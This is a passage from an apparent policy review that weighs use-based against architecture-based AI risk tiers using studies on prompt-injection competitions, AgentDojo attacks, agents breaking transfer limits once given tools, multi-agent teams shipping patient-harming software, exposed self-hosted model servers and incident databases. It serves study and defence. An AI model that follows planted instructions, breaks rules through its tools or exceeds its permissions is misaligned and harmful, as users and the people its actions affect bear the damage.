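Access to tools can lead a model to break rules even without an attacker. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models ordinary requests for bank transfers, with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the wording of the request. The difference between chatbot and agent is partly due to the experiment's design, because a chatbot can't transfer money and the researchers could judge only its advice. But neither architecture nor application domain explains the range from 12% to 85%, since the purpose, the model and the tools were the same throughout.

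Blocking a tool call can prevent harm even if the model keeps attempting it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models with improper requests in six fields. In some runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. The software had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. However, under neutral instructions, it reduced the share of runs in which such an attempt led to personal data in the answer by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, the software lowered the probability that a failure causes harm, but not the probability of failure.

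### Prompt-injection competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to manipulate agents running on 22 models. Some attacks came directly from the agent's user, while others relied on instructions planted in outside material. The average success rate for making an agent take a prohibited action was 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for planted instructions. For breaches of confidentiality, the rates were 7.8% and 29.8%.

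A chatbot that reads no outside content isn't exposed to planted instructions, so these figures are strong evidence that architecture affects the chance of failure. They are weaker evidence than a true experiment would provide, though, because participants chose which attacks to try and adapted them as they went.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Gray Swan AI reports on a later competition that used only planted instructions. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents tested called tools, wrote code or operated a computer, so an architecture-based scheme might well put all of them in its top tier despite the 17-fold difference between models.

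Some attack strategies in that competition worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested, which suggests that part of the weakness is common to many tasks. A competition limited to one task can't show this. LLMail-Inject, for example, collected 208,095 distinct attacks, according to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), but all of them targeted an email assistant.

### Teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. They used five Claude models and typically ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.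 The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour.

The teams' software caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, where a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The two tasks use different safety scores, so their gaps aren't directly comparable. But the model with the largest gap on one task had the smallest on the other, so the number of agents is a poor predictor of how much safety a team loses.

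Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. In a statistical model that accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9. This explanation fitted the news task less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but the teams did much better when one agent was responsible for safety and the manager wrote a safety specification. A score based on the number of agents would be the same with or without these measures.

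Agents that work for different people have additional problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had an agent. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%, even though the team's agents could message one another. When agents had to fit urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, the success rate was 84.3% for the single agent and 70.5% for the team. The gap was 11 points when the agents shared a queue for software changes. None of these settings involved an attacker.

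These differences have several causes. In the computing task, larger teams had more agents that never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The single agent also received every user's request, so the comparison changed the information available as well as the number of agents. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95.3%, above the single agent's, when better instructions told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

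The way agents work together can matter more than how many there are. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) ran GPT-4o in four agent frameworks. The model complied with the rules in 72.1% of cases as a single agent that alternated between reasoning and acting, and in 70.3% in a framework where agents debated decisions. It complied in only 38.5% of cases in a hierarchical framework, where each agent concentrated on its own part of the work. None of these comparisons varied how often a person approves an agent's actions, which is the central feature of most autonomy scales.

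### The same agent in different task areas

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used test that runs the same agent on different kinds of work: banking, travel, office work (email, calendars and files) and messaging on Slack. Researchers plant instructions in the material the agent reads and count how often it carries them out. The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). A later version has 949 cases, including 560 in office work according to *SecOPD* (2026), so an average over all cases mostly reflects that area.

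In August 2026, *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reported the success rate of a new attack on four models without defences, in percent.

| Model | Banking | Messaging | Travel | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 88.9 | 96.2 | 82.1 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.3 | 78.1 | 53.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 76.2 | 62.9 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6 | 100.0 | 77.1 | 28.2 |

Every model was far safer in office work, but this may have little to do with the purpose of the work. *Will the User Ever Know?* points out that the office tasks are longer and use more tools, which gives an attack more chances to fail. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves office work out of its tests because the documents are so long that agents often complete nothing. In a preliminary run, agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of the office cases. This measure counts an agent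 as safe even when it is too confused to follow a planted instruction.

Some newer models resist the benchmark's familiar attacks almost completely. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found no successful attacks in 20 banking cases for either of two current models. The sample is small, and even if attacks succeeded 14% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 20 independent tries. *GRAD* (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash in all four areas and recorded one success in 70 attacks, in messaging. With rates this low, the differences between areas almost disappear. However, participants in the 2026 competition could invent their own attacks and found weaknesses in all 13 models, so a near-zero score on a fixed test doesn't mean that an agent is safe.

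AgentDojo also doesn't measure severity. The planted instructions range from sending a generic email to revealing a login code, and every success counts the same. Accounting for severity could reverse the ranking of areas. In *Kairos* (2026), attacks on an undefended GPT-4.1 agent succeeded in 88.6% of messaging cases and 43.1% of banking cases. If a successful attack cost an average of £10 in messaging and £1,000 in banking (both figures are invented), the expected loss per attack would be £8.86 in messaging and £431 in banking. Use-based tiers are meant to reflect severity, so a benchmark that doesn't measure it can't test their main advantage.

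Studies that cover more application domains give mixed results. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested whether customer-service agents could be manipulated for profit. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support but 2% to 6% of the time in a healthcare portal, a housing chatbot and a second-hand marketplace. By contrast, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found success rates between 59.0% and 70.4% across several industrial tasks. In that study, the type of attack made more difference than the task. Attacks that falsified information succeeded in 74% to 97% of cases, while those that suppressed it succeeded in 27% to 78%.

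### Comparing task areas with architectures, models and defences

Several studies vary both the task area and something about the system, so readers can compare the two effects. A simple measure is the spread, which is the highest failure rate minus the lowest. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Qwen3's failure rate ranges from 32.5% to 96.2% across task areas, a spread of 63.7 points, and the average spread for the four models is 65.3 points. Across models, the failure rate in banking ranges from 57.6% to 88.9%, a spread of 31.3 points, and the average spread for the four areas is 26.5 points.

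The same calculation works for *Kairos*, which tested GPT-4.1 with no defence and with three defences, and for Cartagena and Teixeira's six models. It also works for *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which arranged GPT-4o in seven ways and gave it harmful tasks in a web browser, in coding and on a desktop computer.

| Study | What varied besides the task area | Average spread across areas | Average spread across the other factor |
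|---|---|---|---|
| *Will the User Ever Know?* | 4 models | 65.3 | 26.5 |
| The same, without office work | 4 models | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| *Kairos* | 4 defence settings | 45.8 | 43.5 |
| Hagag and colleagues | 7 arrangements of agents | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | 3 system prompts | 42.5 | 37.3 |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | 6 models | 42.5 | 62.2 |

Task area has a clear lead only in the first row, and that lead disappears if the doubtful office-work results are excluded. The other rows also depend heavily on what the researchers chose to include. In *Kairos*, a filter that detects planted instructions reduced the average attack success rate from 47.0% to 9.5%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 82.7% to 40.1%. The other two defences barely changed the average attack success rate. Without the filter, the spread across defences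 would be only 12.4 points, compared with 54.9 across task areas.

Hagag and colleagues come closest to directly testing architecture against task, because they kept the model the same. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that the agents completed.

| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator and one executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
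| Coordinator and batch executor | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator directing each step | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator and three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |

The spread across arrangements is 35.0 points in the browser, 16.2 in coding and 6.8 on the desktop, an average of 19.3. The spread across environments runs from 5.5 points for the single agent to 33.5 for the coordinator with two specialists, and averages 19.2. The comparison slightly favours architecture, because the range of seven values tends to be wider than the range of three.

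The desktop results distort the comparison in the other direction. The desktop agents completed at most 2% of harmless tasks, so they probably did little harm because they could complete few tasks of any kind. The average rate was 17.0% for the browser and 19.8% for coding, a difference of 2.8 points. Across those two environments, the averages for the seven arrangements ranged from 9.7% to 31.8%, so architecture mattered much more than environment.

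No arrangement was safest in all three environments, however. The coordinator that directed each step had the lowest rate in the browser and nearly the highest in coding. A fixed score for each arrangement would therefore rank some systems wrongly. The environments also differ in the tools they give the agents, so part of the effect of the environment is an effect of architecture.

Cartagena and Teixeira's six fields are closer to the categories of a use-based law. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call averaged 20% in education, 21% in IT operations, 33% in finance and in pharmaceuticals, 54% in law and 56% in human resources. The spread across models is larger than the spread across fields, mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often made no tool calls. Excluding that model reduces the average spread across models from 62.2 points to 22.5.

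Law and human resources were the two safest fields for all six models, so the field seems to have a consistent effect. However, GPT-5.2 was safer in IT operations than in finance or pharmaceuticals, although Cartagena and Teixeira say that no model reverses the order of difficulty. The differences between fields may also reflect the test itself, because each field had its own tools and its own definition of a forbidden call.

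Even if the effect of the field is real, the EU AI Act's tiers would not have captured it. Annex III includes areas for both education and employment, yet they were at opposite ends of the ranking. The agents did almost as badly in IT operations as in education, and Annex III does not list most IT work.

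## Self-hosted models: internet scans and safety tests

An organisation that self-hosts a language model takes over work that the developer would otherwise do. A developer that sells access to its model can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse and close an abuser's account. *Silent Brothers*, a study of self-hosted models by the security research group SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, points out that these controls largely disappear once a developer publishes a model for download. Anyone can then copy it, retrain it and run it on machines the developer cannot see. Self-hosting does let an organisation keep its documents on its own machines, and nobody else can change or withdraw its copy of the model.

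A classification scheme could count self-hosting as a risk factor, but this makes less sense if the problems come from something that often accompanies self-hosting, such as a missing login, rather than from self-hosting itself.

### How self-hosted systems go wrong

RAND lists flaws in the tools, model files and other components that a self-hosted system depends on, as well as weak isolation and misconfigured software. It puts weak access control under a separate heading, but access and hosting are hard to separate in practice.

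Isolation is meant to stop other programs and networks from reaching the model. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows set-up of NVIDIA's agent software that left a local model server without a login. A malicious web page could make the user's browser contact that server and plant lasting instructions in the model, even if the server was not on the public internet.

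An administrator can accidentally expose a self-hosted model by copying an example command. Ollama, a popular free program for running language models, has no login on its local interface, but by default it accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, explains that Ollama's example command for Docker, a tool for packaging software, makes the server reachable from other machines. Docker also routes traffic around a common Linux firewall, so an administrator may believe that a public server is private.

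Attackers can also tamper with components. In January 2026, they published malicious add-ons for n8n, a program that connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive. At least eight of them collected users' credentials, according to Hinton's *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (2026).

### How many servers the scans found

An internet scan contacts public addresses and records which ones respond as a model server would. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues did this almost every day for a year. They tried Ollama's usual port (a port is a numbered entry point on a machine) and asked the servers that answered for their software version and list of models. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covered every port and found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on unusual ones. Later counts come from LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*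 (2026) and from a November 2026 scan by the security company Rapid7, which Cornelißen reports.

Other scans looked for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act through a user's email, calendar and other accounts. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* identified it by the title of its control page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a count by the security company SecurityScorecard.

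| Source | Software | Period | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Ollama | One day, September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama | 293 days | 175,108 in total |
| Xu and colleagues | Ollama | One year to February 2026 | 152,137 addresses in total; 10,473 to 16,821 on a typical day |
| LeakIX | Ollama | February 2026 | About 12,000 |
| Cornelißen | Ollama | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
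| Censys | OpenClaw | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 |
| Infosecurity Magazine | OpenClaw | February 2026 | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses |

The two largest figures are totals of everything seen over many months. On an average day, Xu and colleagues found 13,254 addresses, and 26.4% of all the addresses in their study appeared on only one day. Honeypots, which are fake servers that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers, also inflate some counts. Censys halved its Ollama count after removing machines that looked like honeypots. Of the remaining 10,600, only about 1,500 responded to a test question.

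Counts of OpenClaw differ even more. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing copies in late March 2026. But Hinton reports that in July Censys found 113,926 servers running n8n, more than twice the number running OpenClaw, so fewer than 57,000 were running OpenClaw. Either most of the copies had gone offline by then or the two counts measured different things.

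These scans can't show what share of self-hosted models lacks a login. They count Ollama servers that respond to anyone, but mostly miss servers behind a firewall or a login page. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in another scan, by the company Mysterium VPN, only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints had a login gate. Censys could load most of the OpenClaw control pages but needed a secret token to use them. An "exposed" system may therefore be a server anyone can use or just a visible login page.

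SentinelLABS found that over 48% of Ollama hosts advertised tool calling, and concluded that such hosts can run code and operate other systems. In Ollama, however, this label means only that the model can write a tool call in the correct format. Another program must carry out the call, and a scan of the model server does not reveal whether one is connected. The 48% is therefore better read as the share of hosts with a model suitable for an agent than as the share running one.

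### Signs of misuse

Outsiders find and use these servers. Rapid7 found traces of outsiders on 4,209 of the 7,675 Ollama servers in its scan (54.8%). Anyone who can reach an open server can add models to it, and the additions stay in its public list. On 3,091 servers, the list contained markers apparently left by scanners. On 1,817, it contained models loaded from a bare internet address. Loading a model this way shows whoever controls the address that the server accepts commands and can connect to other machines.

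On 55 servers, model names contained paths to sensitive files, including password files. Someone had evidently tried to read those files, but Cornelißen notes that the names don't prove the attempt worked. Rapid7's figure is strong evidence of unauthorised access but much weaker evidence of loss.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 fake model servers that received 426,832 requests in four weeks, about 1,100 per server per day. The first malicious request came within five hours. In 76.5% of requests, visitors were only looking for information such as model lists and version numbers. In 5.8%, they used a model without permission, and in 0.7%, they tried to tamper with the models or administrative settings. Some tried to replace the model with another, which could let an attacker send harmful tool calls to any program that relied on the server.

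Some intruders use the models to attack other people. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* reports that three operators took over the lab's decoys between March and May 2026. Two of the operators used the decoys to run autonomous hacking tools. Sysdig describes a similar attack tool that relied on an open Ollama server. The attacker didn't need to exploit a software flaw because the server had no login.

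*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of realised harm. The attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The owners of the hijacked servers pay for the computing, and the people whose credentials the agent steals may lose far more. Still, neither the scans nor the honeypots measure the average loss from an open server.

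Classifying systems by use works poorly for this failure mode. An attacker who wants free computing power has little reason to care whether a server normally suggests recipes or ranks job applicants. The server's purpose matters more if the attacker wants its data. Rapid7 found models for searching documents on 28% of the open servers and suspects that many were connected to internal files.

### Are open-weight models less safe?

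A missing login lets strangers use a model, but it doesn't determine how the model responds to them. Experiments that included both open-weight and hosted models show no consistent difference in safety between the two. In the retrieval experiment by An and colleagues, the open-weight Llama 3 8B was safer than the hosted GPT-4o throughout, while Zephyr, an open-weight model without safety training, did far worse than either. In Gray Swan AI's prompt-injection competition, the most and least resistant models were both available only through their developers.

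These results suggest that a model's training matters more than whether people can download it. They don't isolate the effect of hosting, because the models also differ in many other ways. A direct test would run the same model through a developer's service and on a bare server, then repeat the server run with the developer's filters added. If the filters closed the gap between the first two runs, their absence would be the cause, since moving an unchanged model to another machine should not by itself alter its answers.

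Filters outside the model can matter, as the blocking software did in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment. An organisation can install such software on its own server, but it has to choose and maintain the software itself. A self-hosted copy may also differ from the model the developer tested. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the model formats it observed used 4-bit compression, which stores parameters less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A safety score for the uncompressed model may not apply to the compressed one.

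Operators can also remove safeguards deliberately. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. That is only about 0.1% of the hosts, but the scan could detect only instructions that the servers revealed. It would also have missed many models retrained to stop refusing. A customer of a hosted service can write the same instructions, but the developer may notice and close the account.

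### Privacy and dependence on suppliers

The main argument for self-hosting is that an organisation has to trust fewer parties. A hospital that runs a model on an isolated machine doesn't send patient notes to the developer, so a breach at the developer can't reveal them. The hospital can also keep a version it has tested, whereas the developer of a hosted model may change or withdraw it. Self-hosting provides both advantages if the operator keeps the model isolated.

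Direct evidence that self-hosters suffer fewer breaches is much harder to find. Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded Ollama's network traffic to check claims that local models are not private. He found three ways data could leak: open interfaces, settings that make the server answer other machines, and usage data sent by chat programs. This is one blogger's test, but all three leaks come from the software and settings around the model, which a careful operator can change.

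The label "self-hosted" can also be misleading. Cornelißen reports that 79% of the open Ollama servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. Requests to such a model leave the machine, but a listing doesn't prove that anyone sent one. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account, strangers may be able to use the model through that account.

Control over updates also has a drawback, because some operators install none. Xu and colleagues checked five known security flaws in Ollama and found that at most 2.9% of the addresses running an affected version had upgraded by the end of the study. Many others had gone offline. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024. People who leave a server open to the internet are probably worse than average at maintaining it, so these figures shouldn't be applied to every organisation that self-hosts.

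### Open-source software under the EU AI Act

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, whether or not they are self-hosted, unless they are high-risk or fall under the banned practices in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50. The Act therefore still applies to an open-source program that ranks job applicants, because such a program is high-risk.

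Article 53 exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the models have systemic risk. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, so a model that anyone can download may not qualify if its licence is too restrictive. Neither article's requirements depend on where the model runs or whether its server has a login.

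### Hosting or access control?

The scans mostly support classifying systems by access control rather than by hosting. An Ollama server that accepts requests only from its own machine and one that accepts them from the whole internet are both self-hosted, but strangers can directly use only the second. Hosted models have a similar problem when someone steals a customer's access key, though the developer can cancel the key. Lenhard describes a market that resells access obtained with stolen keys and bulk-registered accounts.

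To see what difference the criterion makes, using invented numbers, suppose 200 of 1,000 deployments are self-hosted, 10 of those have no login, and those 10 account for every hijacking. A tier for all self-hosted systems would have a lift of 5, and a tier for servers with no login would have a lift of 100. Both tiers would include every hijacked system, but an inspector using the broader one would have to examine 190 more systems.

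A system's hosting category can also fail to match where the system is reachable. *ASTELD* classes OpenClaw as a local personal agent because its designers meant it to run on the user's own device, but many users have put it on the public internet. A tier based on the intended set-up would miss those users, although it takes seconds to check whether a server responds to requests from the public.

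OpenClaw's failures partly support the same conclusion. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted the weaknesses in reports about OpenClaw's security. Access problems made up 35.3%, exposure 18.4% and injection 16.7%. However, the access category includes agents that exceed their permissions. One user complained that OpenClaw had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, which a login on the server would not have prevented. The study also didn't compare OpenClaw with hosted agents, so it can't show that self-hosting made any of these problems more common.

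A classification could therefore cover most of what a hosting criterion would capture by asking whether outsiders can reach the system without a login, who installs its updates, and what filters it has. These questions would not cover deliberate misuse by the operator, because a login doesn't stop the person who owns the server and no developer can close that person's account.

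## Incident collections sorted by use and by legal tier

Incident collections record reported harm, whereas scans and experiments reveal weaknesses. Some collections also note the system's sector or the tier it would fall into under the EU AI Act. Researchers can use these labels to estimate how many incidents involved uses that the Act bans or treats as high-risk.

### How the collections are built

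The main general collections all depend on news reports. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue whose editors review them and group those about the same event. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. Most contributors had submitted one report, but a few, mainly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds. The database accepts reports of any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Each record names the alleged developer, deployer and victims, and researchers have added other labels, such as the system's goal and the technical cause of its failure.

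AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is more directly useful for studying how AI is used. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a collection of more than 2,200 incidents with labels for sector, technology and purpose.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds its cases automatically by grouping news stories. By mid-2026 it listed about 16,133 incidents and hazards (potential dangers). In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) removed the hazards and merged duplicates across the three collections. They kept 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came only from the monitor.

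The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read the AI Incident Database's reports and label each incident by risk type, severity, purpose and AI Act tier. Because the tracker adds no cases of its own, it is not independent evidence. According to the Repository, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This may be a low standard for the Act's tiers, since the experts who classified systems under the draft Act often disagreed.

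### How many incidents fall in the upper tiers

The current version of the tracker puts 5% of incidents in the prohibited tier and 26% in the high-risk tier. An earlier version, which covered about 1,200 incidents, put 3% and 35% in those tiers. For new cases alone to have cut the high-risk share to 26%, the database would have had to grow by more than a third, even if none of the new incidents were high-risk. Changes to the labelling software probably explain part of the drop, so a difference of nine percentage points is weak evidence of a change in real-world incidents.

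For the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials sorted all 3,791 incidents that the OECD monitor listed between January 2024 and May 2025 by legal category. They gave only rough proportions because the monitor's summaries were often too short to classify precisely.

| Category | Approximate share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Outside the Act's scope, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half |
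| Regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles | 10% |
| Banned practices, or conduct similar enough to consider banning | 20% |
| Areas covered by Annex III | 10% |
| Transparency duties, or hypothetical risks with no harm so far | The rest |

By this count, high-risk systems account for at most about 20% of incidents, with 10% coming through products and up to 10% through Annex III. The Annex III figure is a maximum because many of those incidents fell in a listed area but did not clearly involve a listed use. Those that did involve one included software that scanned CVs, an algorithm that wrongly flagged people on housing benefit for fraud, and a tool that assessed the danger to victims of domestic violence.

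Political deepfakes were the largest group that did not clearly match the list. They concern democratic processes, one of the eight areas, but the list covers systems intended to influence votes, and it is unclear how many video generators fit that description. Officials also considered self-help chatbots, which one member state and several consultation respondents had raised. Some of these count as medical devices and the most harmful may be banned, but most of the others would not be high-risk. The European Commission decided to monitor them and collect more evidence.

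Sexual deepfakes show how quickly such counts can change. In May 2026, the European Commission concluded that the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover systems that generate these deepfakes, because the systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. The July amendment then banned such systems, so the same incidents would now belong in the prohibited tier. Adding a use to the list after it has caused harm makes the list fit past incidents better, so only later incidents can test whether the longer list predicts harm.

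### RiskNet

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) present by far the largest collection with AI Act labels. They searched about 683 million records, mostly news articles, for mentions of AI and had a language model pick out the reports of specific incidents. A report qualified if it identified a main actor, an AI system and a type of incident, along with a time or place. This left 264,776 reports.

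Another program then compared reports in pairs and grouped them only if every report in a group matched every other, which produced 54,386 incidents. Zhang and colleagues chose this strict rule because a looser one had merged more than 260,000 reports into a single "incident". The strict rule can split one incident into several, and in a test on 351 known incidents it produced 476 groups. If it split incidents at the same rate throughout, the collection would contain about 40,000 distinct incidents, and the most heavily reported ones would probably be the most likely to be counted several times.

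Zhang and colleagues assigned AI Act tiers by fine-tuning a language model on expert-labelled incidents and running it on the whole collection. The model's test-set scores varied greatly by label.

| Label | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm arose before or after deployment | 93.6% | 0.34 |
| A person or an AI system caused it | 80.3% | 0.53 |
| Intentional or unintentional | 78.3% | 0.54 |
| AI Act risk level | 54.0% | 0.40 |

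The high accuracy on timing is weak evidence of skill, because nearly all incidents occur after deployment and a model can score well by always giving that answer. The low F1 suggests that this model mostly does so. Neither a larger model nor more training helped much with the risk level. A fine-tuned model with more than twice as many parameters was right 51.4% of the time, and the original model without fine-tuning was right 51.2% of the time.

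The experts' labels are also uncertain. Pairs of experts reached a kappa of 0.74, much higher than in earlier tests of the Act's tiers. But they were correcting labels that a language model had proposed, and starting from the same label may have made their answers more similar.

Zhang and colleagues plot the distribution of incidents over the four tiers, but the labels are too unreliable to support a conclusion about any tier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 incidents are truly high-risk. A model that recognises 54% of them and wrongly adds 15% of the others would label 228 incidents high-risk. That total is close to the true 200, but 120 of the 228 labels would be wrong. A study of how high-risk systems cause harm that relied on these labels would mostly examine other systems. Because the test data are public, researchers could measure how often the model confuses each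 pair of tiers and correct the overall shares, though not the labels of individual incidents.

RiskNet also sorts incidents by type of risk, and these were the most common.

| Type of risk | Share |
|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 19.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 18.2% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11.8% |
| False or misleading information | 11.1% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | 9.1% |
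| Loss of privacy | 5.9% |

The model was only moderately good at assigning these types too, so small differences between rows mean little. The ranking also depends on the source. In the earlier version of the MIT tracker, fraud accounted for 329 of about 1,200 incidents, or 27%, more than twice its share in RiskNet. A timeline in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows the share of incidents due to poor capability or robustness falling every year since 2021, while fraud has risen. Such failures may not have become rarer, since a surge in reported scams would by itself lower their share.

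### Misuse and intended purpose

Fraud and cyberattacks fit poorly in a list of intended uses because the criminal's purpose differs from the provider's. A company may sell voice-cloning software for recording audiobooks, and that remains its intended purpose even if a fraudster uses it to imitate someone's daughter and ask for money. Annex III doesn't list fraud, and adding it would achieve little because someone already breaking the criminal law has no reason to write a risk-management plan.

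The European Commission thinks the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation could cover systems intended for scams if they cause significant financial harm. That would still leave out ordinary products that criminals misuse. One member state suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware, but existing EU law on cyberattacks seemed sufficient to the Commission.

Misuse accounts for so many recorded incidents that researchers have to decide whether to count it. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for evidence that companies had met duties under the EU AI Act and two other frameworks when their systems failed. They began with 1,123 relevant records from the AI Incident Database. Before the legal analysis, they excluded malicious misuse and pure misinformation, which removed about half the records and left 568. Further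 review reduced the sample to 480.

The MIT tracker keeps these cases and lists "Deepfake Video Generation" as the most common primary purpose. This label describes what a system produced in the incident. The developer may have advertised the same system for making films or training videos, and its tier under the Act would depend mainly on that description. News reports rarely quote a product's instructions or contracts, and in many deepfake cases, as Richards and colleagues found, nobody knows who developed or deployed the system. The person or program assigning an AI Act tier to an incident must therefore often guess what those documents say.

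Defenders of the Act can reasonably reply that the high-risk tier is meant to govern companies that sell systems for sensitive decisions, while police and criminal courts deal with fraud. On this view, the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues excluded don't count against the tier. Architecture-based tiers also have difficulty with misuse. A voice cloner with no tools, memory or autonomy would score low on most of the TrustX rubric's dimensions, even though it can help criminals steal money from a bank account.

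*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines who caused the harm and who suffered it in 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two researchers coded each incident for the people harmed, the type of harm and every failure that contributed to it. Most of the incidents arose from how people used the system, and malicious use was a common cause. Most incidents also harmed someone other than the user. The paper contrasts this with an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, in which the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system.

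These findings partly support classifying systems by use, since what people do with a generator largely determines who gets hurt. But the Act relies mainly on the use the provider intends, while the harm in these incidents depended on what users did. Li and colleagues therefore recommend measures such as public education and disclosure alongside technical safeguards. Their coding may overstate the harm in unclear cases, because they assumed the worst when a report did not say what had happened. For example, they assumed a chatbot's advice was wrong when it persuaded someone to have a dog put down.

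### Harms that the collections miss

Press interest determines much of what the collections contain. RiskNet has only one report for 16,197 of its incidents, and 151 for the most heavily covered one. Press interest in AI has also grown. At a conference in early 2026, the OECD (2026) presented data showing that the number of reported incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related news events was stable. Dividing by news events corrects for the growth in coverage but doesn't give a rate of harm, because a system in daily use at thousands of companies may produce no news.

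The press also favours some subjects over others. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes' share of coverage has grown while others' has shrunk. A theme can lose coverage because journalists have grown used to it, even if the harm is as common as before.

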